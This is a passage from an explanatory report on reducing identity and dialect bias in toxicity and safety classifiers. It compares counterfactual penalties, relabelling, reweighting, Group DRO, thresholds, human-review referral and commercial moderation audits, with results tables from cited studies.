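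The score gap can also be zero when both scores are wrong. Blindness gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag both harmless sentences, while the original model would flag only the first. The penalty gave both sentences 0.14, so neither would be flagged.

Among toxic comments that mention an identity, the model with the strongest penalty missed 83 that the original model had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. AUC on the general test set hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the drop in detection. Some of the drop may reflect lower scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5, in which case a platform could recover part of it by lowering the threshold.

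A longer word list would leave fewer terms uncovered. *TIDE* (2023) provides 15,123 identity terms with information about their senses, which matters because "straight" and "black" often have nothing to do with identity. But no list can stop single-word swaps from producing odd sentences that the model then learns from, such as when "Jews" replaces "Christians" in a sentence about going to church.

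### Swaps that should change the score

The penalized model no longer caught 83 toxic comments. One of the researchers judged that 27 of them were abusive because of the particular group they named, so swapping in another group should change the classifier's answer.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries and insults those countries. The post is still hate speech of the same kind if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but it no longer makes sense as an attack on the group if the replacement is "women". A model trained to score all three versions alike has to ignore the connection between the group and the stereotype, even though that connection is much of what makes the original hateful.

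Garg and colleagues had tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where such cases should be less common, but it didn't work. The score gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned nearly identical internal representations for the identity words and used them for toxic comments too.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed applying the penalty only to swaps that were at least as likely as the original sentence, using GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate the likelihoods. They trained classifiers on posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation across groups, in percentage points. The false positive figures come from harmless *New York Times* sentences.

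| Training data and measure | Original model | Penalty on all swaps of harmless posts | Penalty on likely swaps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, F1 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Gab, spread in false positives | 6.6 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Gab, spread in hate caught | 38.3 | 39.6 | 37.5 |
| Stormfront, F1 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 82.0 |
| Stormfront, spread in false positives | 11.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Stormfront, spread in hate caught | 40.8 | 42.5 | 42.8 |

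Choosing the swaps made over-flagging far more even without lowering F1. It did almost nothing for under-protection, as the share of hate the models caught still varied enormously by target group.

Likelihood is also only a rough guide to which swaps are fair. When annotators, who had also written the paper, chose between two possible swaps, their choice matched GPT-2's 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A more awkward problem arises if GPT-2 assigns a harmless sentence about terrorism its highest likelihood when the sentence mentions Muslims. No swap then qualifies, so the penalty does nothing for the kind of sentence that a biased classifier is most likely to flag.

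### Results that do not carry over

A mitigation method that works on one dataset can fail on another. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on comments that mention race, gender or religion, using Civil Comments and a second dataset released by Jigsaw. They applied the methods to four versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and measured how much a model's confidence changed, on average, when a comment named a different group. This measure improved in 36 of 72 combinations of method, model and identity type on Civil Comments, and in 46 of 72 on the Jigsaw data.

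Causal debiasing, a training method meant to stop predictions from depending on the group mentioned, gave the strangest results. The table shows how many models became less sensitive to swaps.

| | Religion | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Jigsaw data | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The reversal is smaller than it looks, and chance could account for some of it. On the Jigsaw data, for example, the gender figure for one BERT model rose from 0.36 to 0.43 points, a change no user would notice, and the religion test had only 200 comments per religion. Either way, a developer who had tried the method on one collection would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

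Adding swapped copies was the only method that reduced swap sensitivity every time. Garg and colleagues got a weaker result from augmentation, though they used an older type of model. For race in Civil Comments, however, the gap in false positive rates between comments mentioning Black people and comments mentioning white people widened in all four models. In one BERT model, that gap rose from 0.5 points to 5.9 and the gap in miss rates rose from 10.0 to 18.5, even though swap sensitivity fell from 3.2 points to 0.5.

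It was already clear that a classifier could pass a swap test and fail equalized odds. Here, training for the swap test made the violation of equalized odds worse. A likely reason is that comments about Black people and comments about white people differ in much more than the identity word. A model that has learned to ignore that word still responds to the rest of the comment, and its use of the word may have been offsetting those responses.

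Balancing the training data by group and label, which is similar to the Wikipedia experiment, also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced swap sensitivity in 58% of cases on Civil Comments and 75% on the Jigsaw data. For one BERT model, it narrowed the gaps between the false positive rates for the three religions but slightly widened the gaps between their miss rates.

### Filtering and relabelling dialect data

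Dialect is harder to handle than identity terms because it affects the grammar, spelling and vocabulary of a whole post, so a developer can't swap it out by replacing one word. The labels are also a problem, since raters who don't recognize a dialect's conventions may mark friendly posts as abusive.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried to train a fairer classifier on 86,000 tweets without first correcting the tweets' labels. One approach, filtering, kept only a third of the tweets and discarded many that were easy for a model to classify, on the theory that easy examples let a classifier rely on shortcuts such as dialect. The other, bias-aware training, pairs the main classifier with a small one whose only input is the tweet's estimated dialect. The small classifier accounts for whatever dialect can predict, which reduces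 the pressure on the main one to learn the same pattern. The developer discards the small classifier after training.

The table shows how often each classifier flagged harmless tweets in African-American English. It also shows the difference between the shares of Black and white authors' tweets that each classifier flagged in a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race.

| Training data or method | False positive rate, African-American English | Gap in flagging, Black and white authors |
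|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Bias-aware training | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of tweets | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

None of the three ways of cutting the training data looks dependable. Keeping only the hardest tweets reduced false positives in the dialect but barely changed the gap between authors. Discarding two thirds of the data at random narrowed that gap more than bias-aware training did. Removing tweets that simple models could classify left the false positive rate at 16.8% but cut the gap to 4.3 points.

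Reducing one bias could also increase another. Zhou and colleagues used bias-aware training to make a classifier rely less on swear words. The classifier then flagged 44% of harmless tweets with swearing, down from 65%, but it flagged 14% of harmless tweets that mention a minority identity, up from 10%. Overall accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 89.7%.

The last row of the table rests on a different idea, that a faithful translation of a harmless tweet into another dialect should also be harmless. Zhou and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 four sample translations and had it rewrite tweets from African-American English into white-aligned English. When a classifier judged the translation of a "toxic" tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 African-American English tweets that raters had labelled toxic. A classifier trained on the corrected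 labels had the lowest false positive rate and the smallest gap between authors, with about a one-point drop in F1.

The three researchers who checked 50 of the new labels agreed with 84% of them on average, which suggests that around 150 of the 954 could be wrong. GPT-3 also changed more than the dialect. In some of the published examples, it removed swearing or replaced a slur with "guy", and a classifier that reacts to such words would be less likely to flag the cleaner version. Zhou and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn against using the method in real applications.

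The comparison of authors has no toxicity labels, so treating any gap in flagging as bias assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. It also used only 12,000 tweets, and about 9% of the people in the underlying survey were Black. If they tweeted as much as everyone else, about 1,100 of the tweets were theirs, and the drop in flagging from 12.6% to 10.6% amounts to about 22 tweets.

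Even so, correcting the labels worked better than every method that left them uncorrected, although the new labels came from a crude automatic process. People who speak the dialect would presumably label the data better, and Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting them.

### Retraining on balanced dialects

The best evidence that data alone can close a dialect gap comes from filters for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had the language model GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 4,616 Standard American English prompts (2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful) in five other varieties of English, then ran the prompts through several safety filters.

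The open-source filter NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard English. It flagged 28 percentage points more when the same requests were written in Chicano English, a variety influenced by Spanish, and 17 points more when they were in African-American English. One prompt, for a picture of a little girl at a table with slices of pizza, scored 0.07 in Standard English and 0.90 in Chicano English.

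The filter may have been reacting to unfamiliar text in general. To test this, Kim and colleagues inserted random typos into the standard prompts. They adjusted the number of typos until each prompt differed from the original as much as its dialect version did, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents the meaning of text and images as lists of numbers. They repeated this with five sets of typos.

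| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged, dialect version | Harmless prompts flagged, typo version |
|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| African-American English | 32.4% | 15.6% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 15.4% |

Typos made almost no difference, so unusual text alone doesn't explain the extra flags. The filter was responding to something in the dialect prompts' wording, but it didn't penalize every dialect. Indian English fared the same as Standard English, and Jamaican English did better.

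The control can't separate the effect of dialect from that of casual speech. Some of the rewritten prompts add phrases like "and stuff" to a terse description of a photograph. A casual version in Standard English might also have scored higher, but the experiment didn't include one. The distance CLIP measured between prompts also may not have matched how differently NSFW-T, a separate model, represented them.

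OpenAI's moderation tool, by contrast, flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts whatever the dialect. But it caught only 30.0% of the harmful prompts in Standard English, 26.9% of those in African-American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Dialect speakers who want to avoid over-flagging would prefer this tool, though it protects everyone less and is slightly worse at catching harmful requests in their dialects.

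Kim and colleagues then looked for the cause by training new classifiers of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts. When all the training prompts were in Standard English, false positive rates in the five dialects differed from the rate for Standard English by 11.5 points on average. When a training set of the same size contained equal shares of all six varieties, the difference was zero. Nobody retrained NSFW-T itself, so its 28-point gap remained.

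Surprisingly few dialect prompts were enough to nearly eliminate the average difference, which was down to 0.1 points when 99% of the training set was Standard English. The set had about 4,150 prompts, so only about 42 were in dialect, spread over five dialects. A substantial gap, of 5.2 points, returned only at 99.5% Standard English. Training on the few dialect prompts more often reduced the gap to 3.0 points, and adding a penalty for the worst-served group reduced it to 2.9. Results varied so much between training runs that neither improvement is certain.

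The same architecture had a large dialect gap or none, depending on the training data, so dialect bias is not built into such models. But the task was very easy. With balanced data, the classifiers got practically every test prompt right, which no moderation classifier does on real posts. GPT-5.4 had turned the harmless photo captions into dense lists of visual details and camera settings, while the harmful prompts came from a different collection and often read like short scenes. A classifier could have learned to tell those two styles apart without learning much about harm. 42 examples might achieve very little on posts where harmful and harmless language look alike.

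No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues had a second language model translate them back into Standard English, and an automatic judge found the same content in 98.5% of cases, so the meaning mostly survived. This check didn't test whether anyone in Kingston or Los Angeles would write that way. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts and covered the same five dialects, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the repair would work for Nigerian or Scottish English, or even for real Chicano English. Kim and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to collect balanced safety data for marginalized dialects.

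### Missing examples and wrong labels

Balancing worked well on the image prompts, while filtering did little for the tweets. Differences in difficulty must explain part of this gap, but so do the labels. Each dialect prompt inherited its label from the standard version, so every harmless one trained the classifier to treat the dialect as harmless. Raters labelled the tweets, and they had probably marked many inoffensive ones as toxic. Adding more tweets labelled by the same raters would have repeated the same errors.

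A developer who finds a gap should therefore check the labels before buying more data. If people who know the dialect or community agree with the labels, and harmless examples are scarce, adding some is likely to help and should do less damage than teaching the model to ignore identity words. If those people disagree with the labels, the developer should relabel the data first. In both cases, the developer has to know which group to look at, and then test again for both false positives and misses, because several of the methods above reduced false positives but left misses as uneven as before.

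More training examples also cannot supply missing context. A classifier whose only input is the text of a post cannot determine whether a new post containing a reclaimed slur came from a friend, even if it was trained on a million carefully labelled posts containing that slur.

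## Experiments that change the training objective, the threshold or the referral to human reviewers

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and alter how the model learns from them, how its scores become decisions, or which decisions go to a human reviewer. Researchers usually test these changes one at a time. Surana combined them on Civil Comments and found that a method that improves fairness by one measure can disable a later safeguard.

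### Three ways of weighting the same comments

Surana trained three versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments, keeping 20,000 more for tuning and 20,000 for testing. The versions differ only in how much each comment counts in training.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ, over N comments. The loss ℓᵢ is the penalty for the model's score on comment i, and it is largest for confident mistakes. Comments that mention no identity, about 91% of the total, account for most of this average.

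Reweighting multiplies each comment's loss by

wᵢ = N / (G × n)

where G is the number of groups and n is the number of comments in comment i's group. Surana defined groups by identity and label together, so harmless comments mentioning Muslims form one group and toxic ones another. Suppose there are 18 groups. A harmless comment that mentions no identity, one of about 135,000, gets a weight of 0.07, while a comment from a group of 200 gets 44. Surana capped the weights at 50 so that a handful of comments could not dominate training. Without the cap, toxic comments would together count as much as harmless ones, although only 8% of comments are toxic, so this method puts calibration at risk from the start.

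Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) tries to minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

minimize over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice each group has a weight q that grows with its loss after every batch of training comments:

q ← q × exp(ηL)

L is the group's loss in that batch, and η, which Surana set to 0.001, controls how quickly the weights change.

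The table gives the main results. "Extra calibration error" is a group's calibration error minus the error for comments that mention no identity.

| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Calibration error, no identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Extra calibration error, white people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
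| Extra calibration error, Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Extra calibration error, gay and lesbian people | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| BPSN AUC, white people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Harmless comments about white people scored above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Reweighting raised BPSN AUC by 0.06 to 0.12 for all eight identity groups, so harmless comments about these groups less often outranked unrelated toxic ones. BNSP AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.12 in the four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments about those groups more often ranked below unrelated harmless ones. The ranking within each group hardly changed, which suggests that reweighting mostly moved both toxic and harmless comments about a group down relative to other comments. Surana could not measure BNSP AUC for comments mentioning Black, Muslim,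 Jewish or gay people, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection those groups lost.

Reweighting also increased the extra calibration error for every group. Most harmless comments about white people scored lower than before, and their average score fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but the share scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. Under ordinary training, a platform that automatically deleted every comment scored above 0.99 would have deleted no harmless comments about the three groups Surana probed (white, Muslim, and gay and lesbian people). Under the two fairness methods, it would have deleted 1.5% to 4.3% of them.

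Those percentages probably represent between two and seven comments per group. One of the comments says that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people, and reweighting raised its score from 0.68 to 0.99. Another calls people "Nazi scum", which many platforms would consider uncivil, so some of these apparent confident errors may be due to doubtful labels.

Group DRO evened out calibration by making it worse everywhere. The calibration error for other comments rose twelvefold, so no group's calibration was measurably worse than theirs. But Surana's version was a poor test of the method. Comments with no identity ended up with 83% of the group weight, although Group DRO is meant to favour the groups on which the model performs worst. This is probably because each batch held only 16 comments. A group can gain weight only when it appears in a batch, and a group that makes up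 0.5% of the data is missing from 92% of batches that size.

### One temperature for everyone

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for a model that is too confident. It divides the model's raw outputs z by a single number T before converting them to probabilities:

p = softmax(z / T)

With T = 2, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.33. A score of 0.5 stays the same, and the order of the comments never changes.

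Surana searched for the best temperature for each of the three models and got 1.0 every time, which leaves the scores unchanged. The ordinary model was already well calibrated on the 91% of comments that dominate the search. The reweighted model's errors were concentrated in the identity groups, and a single temperature can't correct those without making calibration worse for the other comments. Group DRO had raised the scores of most harmless comments in the groups Surana probed, and a temperature can't lower all scores because it only moves them towards or away from 0.5.

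Temperature scaling works much better on a model that is overconfident about everything. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. None of the models' verdicts changed, so every false alarm and miss remained. Hu did not break the results down by identity group, so the test doesn't show whether calibration improved for every group. Multicalibration is better suited to uneven errors like those Surana found, but Surana didn't try it.

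### One threshold per group

Surana also gave each group g its own threshold, searching between 0.1 and 0.9 for the value that minimized

|error rate in group g − error rate for comments with no identity|

on the tuning data, and applied the results to the ordinary model. On the test data, the gap for comments about white people went from 19.9 points to 19.7. It narrowed slightly for comments about Christians and men, but widened for those about women and rose from 9.3 points to 11.2 for those about Muslims.

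An invented example shows why changing the threshold can correct some errors but not others. Two models, one cautious and one confident, score a group's 200 harmless comments and 50 toxic ones. Both give ten of the toxic comments a score of 0.7, 20 a score of 0.8 and 20 a score of 0.95. Both also give 190 of the harmless comments a score of 0.1, but the cautious model gives the other ten 0.6 and the confident model gives them 0.95.

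| Threshold | Cautious model: wrong flags | Confident model: wrong flags | Both models: toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the two models look identical. Raising it to 0.65 fixes all of the cautious model's errors. The confident model keeps all ten wrong flags until the threshold is too high to catch any abuse, because it scores those harmless comments the same as the worst abuse.

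Surana blames the failure of the group thresholds on a tail of confident errors like these. That explanation fits the reweighted model better than the ordinary one, which scored only 0.5% of harmless comments about white people above 0.9. The ordinary model had a broader version of the same problem. Its subgroup AUC for comments about white people was 0.763, so the harmless comment outscored the toxic one in nearly a quarter of pairs, and no threshold can change that order. Noise may also explain some of the failure, since the test groups had only 83 to 566 comments.

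Post-processing looked more promising in earlier work. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained more than a dozen language models on the Civil Comments data and on HateXplain, a smaller set of social-media posts. They then adjusted the finished models' outputs in three ways. One method changes some verdicts at random, with probabilities chosen to equalize error rates across groups. Another, Fair Score Transformer, changes the scores as little as possible while keeping the groups' average scores close, both among toxic comments and among harmless ones. The simplest method only moves the threshold. The researchers measured violations of equalized odds by the larger of the gaps between groups in false positive rate and miss rate.

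Fair Score Transformer, applied to the language model BERT on Civil Comments, cut this gap between comments that mention religion and those that don't from 0.18 to 0.08. The gap fell from 0.10 to 0.05 for comments on gender and sexuality and from 0.10 to 0.09 for comments on race, but it stayed at 0.15 for the LGBT comments within the gender and sexuality category. Baldini and colleagues had much larger groups than Surana, including 3,316 test comments about religion. They fitted the correction to the broad categories, which can leave the gap for a subgroup unchanged, as it did for LGBT comments.

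The gains were also unreliable. On HateXplain, moving the threshold did not help, and improvements from Fair Score Transformer sometimes disappeared on the test data. Changing decisions at random still narrowed the gaps, but in some cases it lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless posts) by more than six points.

Across training runs with different random seeds, one large model's gap on HateXplain ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A smaller gap after retraining may therefore be due to chance. Surana's confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they don't account for variation between seeds.

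Thresholds fitted on one site may not suit another. When Surana ran the ordinary model on HateXplain without retraining it, AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, barely better than chance.

### Which comments reach a person

With abstention, the platform refers the comments the model is least confident about to human reviewers and decides the rest automatically. The model's confidence in a score p is max(p, 1 − p), so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally confident. In the invented example, reviewers would see the cautious model's ten mistakes first and the confident model's among the last.

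Abstention worked very well overall with the ordinary model. The last three columns show how many percentage points higher the error rate was for comments about each group than for comments that mention no identity group.

| Share decided automatically | Error rate, all comments | White people | Muslims | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
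| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

When 30% of comments were referred to human reviewers, the overall error rate fell by 86%, but the rate for comments about white people only halved, from about 25% to about 12%. As a result, the error rate for these comments rose from less than five times the overall rate to about 16 times.

Most of the errors that remained after referral to human reviewers were probably missed abuse, although Surana points to harmless comments with high scores. The comments referred between the 80% and 70% levels had an error rate of about 5%. Since the model was well calibrated overall, those still decided automatically must have had a confidence of about 0.95 or more. Almost no harmless comments about white people scored that high. If Surana applied one cut-off to all comments, the remaining errors must mostly have been toxic comments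 that the model scored below about 0.05. Human review would then have fixed much of the over-flagging but left under-protection in place.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same weakness earlier, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained BERT on Civil Comments and examined comments that mention Christianity, which are usually harmless. The model was least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christianity. As it referred more cases, its accuracy on that group rose at some points and fell at others, while its average accuracy kept rising. On five datasets, including photographs and chest X-rays, abstention helped the group with the lowest accuracy less than withholding the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group would have.

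Jones and colleagues explain this with a quantity called the margin. They measure confidence as ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives its own answer. The margin m equals the confidence when the answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. If the platform refers everything with a confidence below τ, the accuracy on the rest is

A(τ) = P(m ≥ τ) / (P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ))

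Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the platform refers everything with a confidence below 1 (a score between 0.12 and 0.88) to human reviewers.

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy before referral | Share referred | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 16% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 62% | 82.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 67% | 31.8% |

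Referral cuts the error rate of the automatic decisions by more than nine tenths in the best-served group and by about two fifths in the middle group, but raises it in the worst-served group. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions of this kind, referring more cases makes the automatic decisions more accurate if their accuracy started above 50% and less accurate if it started below.

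In this example, the platform refers 62% of comments about the middle group and only 16% of those about the best-served group. If it hides comments until someone has read them, people writing about the middle group face most of the delays. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, and *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that referral creates its own trade-offs in fairness and workload.

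### Two opposite results for Group DRO

When Jones and colleagues trained their models with Group DRO, accuracy became similar across groups, and referring more cases then improved accuracy in the worst-served group on every dataset. Surana, by contrast, found that under Group DRO the error rate on automatic decisions rose as the model referred more comments, and concluded that Group DRO and referral do not work together.

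The scores may explain this. Suppose the model gives most harmless comments a score of 0.13 instead of 0.01, and gives a few harmless comments 0.99. The many correct decisions then have a confidence of 0.87 and the few wrong ones 0.99, so a platform that refers its least confident decisions first refers the correct ones before the wrong ones.

Both experiments used Civil Comments, so the data alone can't explain why their results differ. Jones and colleagues divided the comments into only four groups, by toxicity and mention of Christianity, and Group DRO evened out accuracy between them. Surana used many more groups, and the training left most of the weight on comments that mention no identity. Surana's result shows a risk of using Group DRO when the training fails, but it doesn't show that abstention fails when the training succeeds. A developer with dozens of small groups may still find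 it hard to make the training succeed.

### Better ways to choose what people review

How much human review helps also depends on the model. In Hu's test, referring the half of the items that one model was least confident about cut its error rate on the rest from 13.6% to 4.4%. Another model's error rate fell only from about 32% to 25%.

A second model can learn to predict when an LLM moderator is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained one on signals including the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderator's stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the best simple confidence rule referred 331 of about 900 verdicts to human reviewers, while the learned rule referred 148. The costs they report imply that each rule caught about 100 of the 150 errors. The learned rule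 therefore took much less of the reviewers' time but still missed about a third of the errors. On a set of short videos, it brought no improvement for some moderator models.

Bachar and colleagues chose the cut-off by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an error, which they estimated from the customers a company would lose. Their estimate doesn't account for who the error harms, and they don't report results by identity group.

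Another option is to refer comments in which an identity word has a large influence on the score, however confident the model is. Wang and colleagues measured this influence for 4,000 predictions on comments mentioning Black or white people. In the half with the most influence, swapping the group changed the model's confidence by 5 points on average, compared with 0.1 points in the other half. Using a large language model to pick out the biased predictions worked less well, as the ones it picked changed by 4.4 points and the rest by 2.4. Wang and colleagues did not test the influence measure as a referral rule. Such a rule might catch harmless comments that a model flags for the word "gay", but it would be less useful for abuse that names no group.

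### When mitigations add up

The most encouraging result for combined methods comes from a system that does not retrain the original classifiers. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to combine the outputs of three existing classifiers. They trained one version on ordinary examples. For the second, they added copies of the examples with the identities changed, and drew more heavily on groups for which the first version gave harmless texts high scores or harmful texts low ones.

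Their main measure is the average variance of the scores within sets of texts that differ only in the identity mentioned:

ACV = (1/N) Σ Var(Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ contains the scores for set i. It fell by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. Because variance is a squared quantity, a 66% cut corresponds to a drop of roughly 40% in the typical spread. A standard measure of detection quality fell by only 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence on the original test set.

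In the examples Sturman and colleagues give, both kinds of error decreased. The score for a harmless question about advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while the score for a request for a letter threatening Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94. The small model had learned to rely less on the two inputs that reacted most to identity, which was possible only because it had better inputs available. They acknowledge that the method may fail when every useful input is biased. The training and test texts also came from the same process, in which a language model wrote or altered them, so the gain might be smaller on real posts. The main figures also do not separate the effect of the added copies from that of the resampling.

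Wang and colleagues combined changes to the data with a change to the objective. They added a penalty for relying on identity words:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

L_task is the ordinary loss, L_debias is the average influence of the identity words on the prediction, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Used alone, the penalty consistently narrowed the gaps in miss rates, which few of the methods that change the data did. For gender, it worked almost as well when it covered only a few pronouns instead of 222 words per gender.

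Combining one version of the penalty with swapped copies nearly eliminated the model's sensitivity to swaps between Black and white people. Its confidence changed by an average of 0.001 points, compared with 0.55 for the copies alone and 1.47 for the penalty alone. But Wang and colleagues tested the combination only for sensitivity to swaps. The copies alone had widened the gaps in error rates between racial groups, and nobody has shown that the combination avoids this.

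Outside moderation, the evidence is mixed. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes a study of 60 combinations of mitigation methods on four datasets. In aggregate, using more methods improved fairness and lowered accuracy, but there were many exceptions. The original study, *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022), found a clear improvement in fairness between groups but not between similar individuals.

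Two newer studies are less favourable to combining methods. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined a training method with a later correction of the outputs, and the results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) tested rules that withhold a model's answer in sensitive cases. Adding the rules to the unmodified model gave the largest reduction in the worst discrimination in 67% of cases, while adding them to a model already trained for fairness did so in only 22%. Its authors suspect that retraining had created new faults that the rules did not cover.

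The different requirements of each repair can explain these results. A single temperature works when the scores are wrong in the same way for everyone. A group threshold requires a model that ranks the group's toxic comments above its harmless ones, and abstention requires mistakes to have low confidence in every group. Training changes that improve the ranking within a group therefore help the repairs that follow. Surana's reweighting did not change that ranking and created confident errors, so it did not make group thresholds more effective and made abstention less useful.

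A developer should therefore choose thresholds and referral rules after the last round of training, and recheck them for each group whenever the model changes. Referral based on confidence will still miss errors the classifier makes with high confidence, so the platform also needs to send reviewers a random sample of the decisions it would otherwise automate. If reviewers checked 1,000 automatic decisions on comments about white people, they would find about 120 mistakes at the error rate Surana measured with 30% of comments referred.

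## Audits of moderation tools by identity group and dialect

The experiments in the last two sections mostly used models that researchers could retrain or adjust. Many websites instead use moderation tools from companies such as Google, Amazon or OpenAI. They send a comment to the tool and get back a score, but never see the model or its training data. Outside researchers can't see these either, so they audit the tools by sending them chosen texts and studying the scores.

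### How outsiders test a closed tool

The most direct method uses a dataset that people have labelled. The auditor sends every text to the tool, picks a threshold, and compares false positive rates and miss rates between groups. This measures actual errors, provided the labels are right. But the rates may differ because one group's texts are harder to classify. If a dataset's harmless comments about Muslims come mostly from arguments about terrorism, the tool may flag many of them even if the word "Muslim" has no effect on its scores.

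Paired sentences that differ in one identity word, as in the test for counterfactual token fairness, avoid that problem, but the result depends on which sentence the auditor uses as the baseline. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, reports scores averaged across the services of 0.42 for "Being Muslim is fun", 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun" and 0.21 for "Being Asian is fun". The penalty for "Muslim" is 0.06 relative to "Christian" and 0.21 relative to "Asian". Swapping identity words also cannot test how a tool handles abuse that names no group.

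HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, covers more than identity words. It includes negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (posts that quote or answer hate to oppose it). Perspective had fewer weaknesses on HateCheck than the research models of the time but still performed poorly on all three.

An auditor can also hide words in different combinations and calculate how much each one contributes to the score. If "gay" raises the score of a harmless sentence by 0.2, the training comments may have contained too few harmless uses of the word, or raters may have mislabelled friendly ones. The scores look the same either way, so an audit can measure a disparity without finding its cause.

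### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated the main tests a few months later.

They used four English-language datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts that imply stereotypes, and ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that insult a group without slurs. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the miss rate.

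| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

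Every service missed a larger share of the implied hate in SBIC and ToxiGen than of the abuse in Civil Comments. One apparent exception, OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen, is probably a mistake. Half the ToxiGen sentences are hateful, so that miss rate and the reported false-positive rate of 5.6% would give an accuracy of about 81%. The paper reports 70.3%, which implies a miss rate of about 54%.

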